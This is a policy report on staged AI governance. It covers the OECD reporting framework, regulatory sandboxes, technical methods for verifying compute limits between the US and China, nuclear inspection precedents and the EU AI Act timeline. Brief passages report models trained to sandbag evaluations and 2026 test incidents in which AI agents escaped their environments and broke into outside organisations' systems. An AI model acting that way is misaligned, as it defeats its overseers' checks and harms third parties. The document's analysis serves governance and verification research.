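The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers included no way to show whether anyone followed it. The G7 therefore asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to design a reporting form. Twenty organisations from ten countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies, tried a draft between 19 July and 6 September 2024.

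The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) sets out the pilot participants' complaints. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine asked what terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "significant incidents" meant. The complaint about undefined terms was the most important, because a company that can define "significant incident" for itself can choose what to report.

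The OECD kept the answers in the pilot confidential to encourage candour, but it published the answers to the version launched in February 2025 under each organisation's name. The pilot was therefore a good way to test the questions, but it gave little evidence of how frankly companies would answer in public.

The OECD (2025) said at the launch that it wanted comparable reporting. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the first reports varied widely, partly because the form imposed little structure. Pilot participants had identified the problem, but the launched version did not solve it. After a second pilot, the OECD released a simpler version in May 2026 and invited smaller firms and companies that only use AI to take part.

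The OECD's public list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. The list has no report under the name of Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but it includes reports from the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Much of the growth therefore came from organisations that do not build frontier AI.

At least 15 of the organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. Others, including the Japanese technology group SoftBank, had not done so by mid-November, and they face no penalty if they never do. The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. Its project shows that several leading developers will describe their safety practices publicly when asked, which is useful for a first stage built on transparency. A later stage would need someone to compare those descriptions with what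 the companies do.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before general release, usually for a limited time and with few customers. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, and 41 of them ran tests. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch. This figure shows that the sandbox helped firms, but not that it improved the rules. The regulator did learn that banks were refusing accounts to some of the new firms, an obstacle that its own rules had not created.

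A Norwegian case shows more directly how a sandbox can inform the law. The country's data protection authority worked with the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict who would need extra help to return from sick leave. They concluded that the law probably allowed the agency to use such a model, but they also found a specific gap for lawmakers to fill, because it was much less clear whether the agency could train one on past claimants' records.

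The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027. Spain admitted 12 high-risk AI systems to its sandbox in 2025, and that December its AI agency drew on the pilot to publish 16 guides to complying with the act. The postponement is a warning for anyone planning a staged treaty, because a sandbox is a modest project and EU countries already share a legislature and a court.

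Under the act, regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the rules during a sandbox trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. This encourages companies to admit problems. But the final report becomes public only if both the company and the regulator agree, so a company may be able to limit what other regulators learn from its failure.

Sandboxes work best for products with a specific purpose. A regulator can list most of the ways a sick-leave predictor might harm someone, but cannot do the same for a general-purpose model. Some of the worst risks from frontier AI also arise before release, for example if someone steals the model or it misbehaves while the developer is using it internally.

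### What willing participants cannot show

These pilots have produced better methods and working relations between institutes, and they show roughly how much work testing takes. In the 2025 exercise on fraud and data leaks, testing two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages produced about 2,800 records of behaviour for people to assess. Korea and Singapore later checked only a tenth of their 660 runs by hand and relied on an AI judge for the rest. In the runs they checked, the judge disagreed with people on 18% of safety verdicts. A regime that tested every frontier model for many dangers would have to hire far more reviewers or accept more errors.

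The pilots provide much less evidence about how companies and governments would behave under binding rules, because nobody in them had a reason to cheat. Every participant had volunteered, and no institute in the joint tests could have stopped a release. The first exercise named its model but asked it only harmless questions. In later exercises, the institutes did not say which scores belonged to which model, so even a very bad result could not embarrass a developer.

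A developer whose licence depends on test results might train its model on the test questions, submit a weaker version or teach the model to hide what it can do. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their partners studied this last method in 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Though small, the experiment is more useful to a future inspectorate as evidence about cheating than the exercises in which developers cooperated.

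Keeping test questions hidden from developers would make it harder for them to train their models on the test. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST opened a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and developers choose whether to submit a model. The US government's tests of models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

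### How to design a pilot that informs the next stage

A pilot should start with a specific question that could have an unwelcome answer, such as whether three institutes testing the same model separately would agree that it exceeds a limit. A question like "How can institutes work together?" is too vague. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members already agree that testers should set their objectives in advance.

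The organisers also need to decide beforehand what would count as success, and to run enough trials to measure it. Suppose they hide 20 models with a forbidden ability among harmless ones, and the testers find all 20. Testers who miss 14% of such models would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. To be equally confident that the testers miss no more than 5%, the organisers would need to hide 59 models and the testers would need to find them all.

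Pilots should publish their failures. Singapore's original score of 89.9% was one of the most useful results of the 2024 exercise, because it showed that a competent institute could be off by several percentage points for purely technical reasons. In their report on the exercise, the institutes suggested registering test plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want outside testers who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. Some details, such as test questions about biological weapons, would have to stay secret, but organisers could still publish how often a method failed.

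Finally, a decision has to depend on the pilot's result. France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. None of the joint exercises was tied to such a decision. Before a pilot begins, governments could agree to start binding tests on a fixed date if the institutes reach the same verdict in at least 95% of cases.

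They would also have to agree on what happens if the pilot fails. If failure cancelled the next stage, a government that disliked that stage could make the pilot fail. One alternative is to start the stage anyway, with a safety margin equal to the gap between the institutes' scores. In the 2024 reading test, the highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart. With that margin, a limit of 80 would become 70.6, and all three institutes would have stopped the model. The margin would also stop some harmless models, giving developers a strong reason to help make the tests more accurate.

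## What would a trial of verification between rival states have to show?

Unlike the institutes that volunteered for joint tests, the United States and China would each have a strong reason to cheat on an agreement to limit training, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A trial between them would have to show that inspectors can catch a determined cheat, seldom accuse an honest party, and do not learn the host's secrets. These aims conflict because inspectors who see more will catch more cheating but also learn more secrets, and more sensitive detection methods will raise more false alarms.

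### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a state has described its declared computing accurately and that it has no large undeclared projects.

A check would begin with each state declaring where its data centres are, how many chips of each type they hold and how much power they draw. The other state could compare the totals with chip makers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is also a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

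Next, inspectors would confirm that the chips are at their listed locations. They could visit and count them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that this could start immediately if governments granted access. A cheaper option is a video tour in which a remote auditor directs the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such tours to enforce export controls first, which would also test the method for later AI agreements.

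Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A cheat can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

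### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they must still find out what the chips are computing. Most importantly, they need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one to answer users, which is called *inference*. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, whereas copies of a finished model can answer separate questions without contacting one another. Sensors can often detect this difference without reading any of the data.

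Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on data traffic between two linked machines with two chips each. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Answering text questions stayed far below it, but generating images came close, at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly broke the limit, so a real agreement would need an exception, which a cheat might try to exploit.

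The researchers also tried a training method that cut total communication traffic about a hundredfold, and concluded that the limit still worked. Better methods of this kind are the main threat to the idea. The test also relied on software running on the host's own machines, and a hostile state could alter that software.

A sensor outside the machine avoids that problem. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on declared work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it, so inspectors did not have to guess how a cheat would disguise training. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

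The detector learns from a baseline recording of legitimate work, so its reliability depends on that recording. If inspectors fail to record a legitimate activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the host does it, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and not sound the alarm. Inspectors can check for this by running some known training to see whether the alarm sounds, although this does not expose every corrupted baseline.

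Kimpson did not test a cheat who studies the detector and adapts to it. Two earlier studies he cites suggest that such a cheat could be hard to catch. Their detectors learned from examples to identify training, and did so with 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way it had not learned.

### Confirming a workload without seeing it

Some rules require more than telling training from inference. Inspectors might have to confirm that a company ran only models that had passed a safety test, although the company would not hand over its models or its customers' messages. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes the following procedure:

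1. Devices called network taps capture the traffic to and from the machines. The host stores the records, which never leave the site.
2. The inspectors receive only a *hash* of each record, a short code that a formula computes from the data. They cannot work backwards from the hash to the data, but if the host later changes a single character, the hash will no longer match.
3. The inspectors choose some records at random, and the host has to enter the originals into a set of isolated computers.
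4. Those computers repeat the work, check the result against the record and release only an answer in a form that both governments have agreed on, such as whether the host used a declared model.

The host does not know which records the inspectors will choose, so it has to keep honest records of everything. Neither government would trust a processor the other had supplied, so each would bring its own. The inspectors would accept a result only if both sets of computers produced it.

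The taps need similar care, because a dishonest inspector could use them to smuggle secrets out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that closes off hidden channels. It relies partly on passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre without any software. According to the project's summary, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

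When a computation is repeated, the same model can give slightly different results on the same input, because the order in which chips add up rounded numbers varies. A mismatch may therefore have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation among the engineering problems. They also think it will probably remain possible to evade both sensors and network taps until research advances.

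Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. So far it is only a design, and he published the draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. Where inspectors cannot confirm what chips are doing, the cruder solution in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is to switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off.

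### What people and intelligence agencies can add

A large AI project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal a breach. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly simple and ready to use. How well these work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. A small, carefully chosen team could keep quiet, and an employee who informed on an authoritarian government would take an enormous risk. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's consent, but a government that shows this evidence to others may reveal its sources and methods.

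AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the human approach much further. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. The article argues that this could verify detailed limits on AI research without any new technology, and that companies would lose little because rivals can already steal their secrets.

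The technical argument is fairly convincing, because it would be very difficult to hide a large project from someone who reads the company's messages and sees its computing bills. The argument about secrets is weaker. A spy may get part of a training method months late, while an invited inspector could read all of it the same day. The leading country would lose more from this, and the inspections could speed up the competitor that the agreement was supposed to slow down.

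### Which methods work today?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. States can already verify agreements to pool resources.

This seems to contradict AI Frontiers because the two start from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. The need to keep secrets therefore accounts for much of the five years.

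| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip sales records | Usable now | Smuggled chips and unknown owners |
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Labour, and no view between visits |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |
| Intelligence | Usable now | Evidence that is hard to share |
| Location checks by signal timing | Close to ready | Copied keys |
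| Power and traffic sensors | Small prototypes | Disguised work and false alarms |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Designs and early prototypes | Innocent mismatches |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | Needs research | Years before enough chips have them |

Tampering with the equipment should leave traces, but it does not have to be impossible. Ansari argues for this lower standard, which the IAEA also uses. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A hidden flaw added at the factory is more worrying, because every chip in the production run would have it.

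### How many racks should inspectors check?

Inspectors cannot examine every rack of chips in a large data centre, but checking a random sample can often reveal misuse. Suppose a state misuses 1% of the racks and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each chosen rack has a 99% chance of being properly used, so the chance that all 300 are is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused rack.

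The 95% figure assumes that inspectors recognise misuse whenever they look at it. If they recognise it only half the time, the probability falls to about 78%. It also falls if the state cheats on a smaller scale. If only one rack in a thousand is misused, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding any misuse, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. But if misuse on this scale continues for a year and inspectors check a new random sample of 300 racks every month, they have a 97% chance of finding it.

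None of this helps at a site the state has not declared. Inspectors could check every rack on the list and still have no chance of finding one in an undeclared building.

Someone has to look for hidden sites from outside, and large sites are much easier to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that reads satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment.

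Those results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be hard to hide. At the usual efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but three days to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ in MIRI's treaty. Inspectors would therefore have to search for hidden sites much more thoroughly to enforce a low limit than a high one.

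### What false alarms cost

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, the same rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The estimate is very rough because it comes from a single alarm. The true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 350 hours, which would still give inspectors nearly 30 false alarms an hour.

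Inspectors could reduce false alarms by ignoring isolated ones. A large training run would set off thousands of sensors together, while most faults would affect one chip at a time. But inspectors would then miss small-scale misuse, and a software update could still set off every sensor in the building at once.

False alarms also affect visits. If an inspector wrongly suspects 1% of honest racks, a visit that samples 300 racks in a completely honest data centre will produce about three false accusations. If the host misuses 1% of its racks, the sample will contain about three real breaches and produce about three false alarms, so any single alarm is as likely to be wrong as right. To make only one false accusation in ten visits, inspectors would have to wrongly suspect no more than about one honest rack in 3,000.

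After each alarm, the host must open more of its records to show that it did not cheat, and opponents of the agreement in the other country will call the alarm proof of cheating. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. But if they excused every fault, a cheat could always claim to have had one. He wants the two sides to use tests to find the common causes of false alarms, and to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

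### Lessons from nuclear inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspecting suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

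Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose instruments had recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test. Three random visits would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven a 7% chance. Inspectors would have done better choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the gap between three and seven mainly reflected how much doubt Washington could accept and how much spying Moscow feared. Better instruments would have narrowed the dispute by leaving fewer tremors to explain.

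In AI verification, Daley expects better programs for analysing power or network data to detect more cheating, but they could also reveal more of the host's secrets from the same data. The host would then want to release less. A trial should therefore measure how much inspectors learn by accident as well as how much cheating they detect.

A later dispute over nuclear tests ended better. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country ratified it for 16 years. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit and that the United States could not verify Soviet tests well enough. Verification was difficult partly because the hard rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one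 of the same size.

The two governments dealt with this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each country exploded one nuclear device at its own test site, the United States in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet Union at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, while visiting scientists from the other country measured the explosion with their own instruments. The Americans favoured a cable buried close to the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the wave showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements from farther away. The experiment let both sides try the two methods on the same explosions.

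In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment contributed to this, as did much better relations and both leaders' desire for agreements. The two sides had been arguing about whether the methods could work, and the experiment gave them practical experience of using them at a rival's most secret sites.

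AI verifiers would have a harder task than measuring the size of one explosion at a time and place the host had announced. The 1988 experiment showed that the instruments worked and that the visitors could use them, but it did not test whether they could detect cheating, because the hosts were not trying to deceive anyone.

From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. Britain had to keep the design of a real warhead secret from the Norwegians, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries build nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, and British inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock weapon containing a radioactive cobalt source.

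The partners also designed an *information barrier*, a detector that measures radiation from a closed container but shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. The main difficulty was trusting the device. The host would not let inspectors take it away after it had measured a real weapon, since it might contain secrets, and the inspectors could not be sure the host hadn't altered it. One partial answer is to build several identical devices and let inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Network taps in a data centre raise the same problem, and the same answer might help. But Britain and Norway were allies using a mock weapon, so their trials are weak evidence of how a rival would behave.

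### A trial at two data centres

A good AI trial would use real equipment at rival sites, as in 1988, protect secrets in the way Britain and Norway practised, and include a team that tries to cheat. The United States and China would each offer one commercial data centre with about 10,000 advanced chips and no military work. They could start with models that anyone can download, so that an early mistake would expose nothing valuable, and then repeat the trial on a company's current models.

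The rival states would need a simple rule to check. Daley suggests requiring each side to declare any training run above an agreed size before it starts. This rule suits a trial well, and neither country would have to give up a training run to take part.

A team assigned to cheat at each site would try to break the rule on days unknown to the inspectors. It could hide training among permitted work, falsely describe a job, move chips off the inventory or tamper with the sensors. A referee from a third country would keep a sealed record of every attempt, so that neither government could later change what counted as a breach.

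Choosing the team to attack the system is difficult. The host's own experts know the site best, but they have good reason to save their best tricks for after the treaty is signed. Specialists from other countries, offered a prize for every breach the inspectors miss, would try harder. Each government should also attack a copy of the system at home, so that it can learn how far to trust the equipment without having to publish the results. Cankaya notes that a future cheat could also practise on a copy.

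To pass the trial, inspectors might have to catch at least 95% of breaches within a week. That is soon enough for large projects, since a training run that needs 100 days would be only 7% complete by then. This deadline would also let the monitors wait until an alarm had lasted for hours before calling anyone, which would eliminate many false alarms.

At 95% confidence, that again means catching 59 attempts out of 59, or at least 92 out of 93. If each attempt lasted a week, running them one after another would take more than a year, so the team would have to run several at once in separate parts of the building. The governments might also allow at most one false alarm a month serious enough to require a visit. To show this with the same confidence, the inspectors would need about 90 days of honest operation without such an alarm.

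The agreement would also list what inspectors may see, such as the number of chips, the hashes and the final answers, and would exclude model weights, code and customer data. The hosts should test those limits as rigorously as the inspectors test the site. Each host could plant false secrets in its data centre, such as an invented training method, and the referee could ask the visiting country's best analysts to work them out from everything the inspectors brought home. If the analysts succeeded, that would show the inspectors had seen too much.

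Hidden sites need a separate exercise. A third country could set up clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips in secret locations, and both governments could look for them. Their intelligence agencies would not want to announce what they found, because that would show what they can see. But each government would still learn how small a hidden site it could detect, which it must know before it can accept a limit on training.

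Researchers have already built some of the equipment. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototype network taps, and Amodo also built a device that limits traffic between machines. But no rival government took part in these tests. Moving from a few chips to 10,000 would also cause faults that can't occur in a small prototype, and fixing them would probably take up the first months of a trial.

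The results of a successful trial would soon go out of date. AMC Insights (2026), which proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons, observes that the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. A new chip could draw power differently, and a new training method could send less data between machines. After each such change, the two governments would have to repeat at least part of the trial, with a cheating team that had studied the previous results.

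## Do the later and stricter stages arrive?

A successful trial shows that governments could move to a stricter stage, but they still may not do it. The European Union's AI Act is the best test so far, because in 2024 lawmakers wrote its stages and their dates into binding law. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI, took effect on time. But a law postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, came into force six days before those rules were due to apply. Two older climate policy schemes have had longer to reach their later stages, and they help to explain why some stages go ahead.

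### What the EU planned and what it changed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with rules due to start over the following three years. The first stage banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. The second required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models also had to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties for the first year.

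The act classes AI as high-risk if companies or public bodies use it in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

| Rules | Original start | Start date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
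| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates, delaying the two high-risk stages by 16 and 12 months. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's AI Office gains sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and may enter business premises in the EU for inspections.

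The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models. Citing the Omnibus as proof that the EU gave up on regulating frontier AI is therefore misleading. The stage that introduces these duties is still incomplete, however, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A standard sets out in detail how a company can meet a general duty, for example how to test a hiring tool for bias. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025. The act also allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards were missing, but the European Union's regulation lists these as late too.

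National governments were slow too. Each had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be its single contact point for supervising the market. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Companies and some governments had been asking for a delay since mid-2025. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said in September that the EU should halt the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. France and Germany backed a delay in November.

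The Commission at first refused to delay. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted the standards and authorities to be ready instead. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commission published a package of changes to EU digital laws that included the delay. More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the wider package, which they saw as an attack on digital rights. Parliament and EU ministers adopted the AI part in June 2026.

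The companies had asked to pause both sets of rules but got a delay only for the set that lacked standards and supervisors, so lobbying alone does not explain the result. Even supporters of the act found it hard to answer the argument that a company can't follow a standard that does not exist. Most EU governments missed their own deadline, and their lateness then became a reason to postpone companies' duties. Plans that make a later stage depend on the readiness of tools or institutions could be delayed in the same way.

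The Commission had proposed that rules for the sensitive areas start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and in December 2027 at the latest. The final law dropped the first condition and kept only the latest possible start dates, which the industry association Leaseurope describes as fixed. Companies can plan around these dates, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

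The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they begin. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit before that date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would give developers a reason to rush out models just before each stage begins.

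### A voluntary code as a bridge

The duties for general-purpose models also began without formal standards, but the EU had a substitute, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties started. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

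Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

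Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). The Commission's list now has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other chapters as "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the first list, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the current one.

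Meta refused to sign any part of the code. In a post quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the act. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies had a choice, though a company that refuses must still obey the act and prove its compliance in some other way.

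Refusing carried little risk at first, because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules before August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. The one-year delay gave developers time to prepare, but nobody with legal powers was checking whether signatories kept their promises during that time.

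The code worked well as an interim measure for companies willing to adopt it, giving most leading Western developers a common description of what the law expected before the regulator could punish them. It has done less to bring in other companies, and the Omnibus removed one way of doing so. The original act let the Commission approve a code through a legal act that gave it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers deleted that power, arguing in part that such codes have limited legal effect anyway.

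### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had used the time to prepare their documents and either sign the code or comply in another way. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

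The office had faced a difficult first case that summer. During tests, an OpenAI agent escaped its environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

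OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which summarises reporting by Euronews. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. In November it asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

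The act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this puts the tests outside the act. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run, so duties to manage serious risks apply before release. If the lawyers are right, the stage that arrived on time does not cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

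By late November, the only step the office had taken publicly was to request information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the requests followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

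Capacity may well be the tighter limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By Agence Europe's broader count, 40 of the 140 people in the AI Office work on AI safety. The detailed procedure for testing models and imposing fines took effect only on 10 August, so four months without a penalty is weak evidence that the office is unwilling to impose one.

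### The carbon market that crashed in its pilot

The EU has run a staged scheme before, the Emissions Trading System, and its pilot went badly. A factory or power station needs a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and can sell any permits it does not use. If permits are scarce, their price gives companies a reason to cut emissions. The pilot ran from 2005 to 2007, and a stricter phase was due to follow in 2008.

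Governments had to decide how many permits to issue before anyone had reliable measurements of each plant's emissions. EDF, the American environmental group, explains that they used estimates instead. Industry lobbied heavily for generous allocations. According to EWEA (2007), the Commission held that it had needed to make concessions to get the scheme running.

The first verified emissions figures, published in spring 2006, showed that several countries had emitted much less than expected. IEMA (2006) reported that the price of a permit fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May. By September 2007 it was about 10 cents, according to Ifri's *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (2007).

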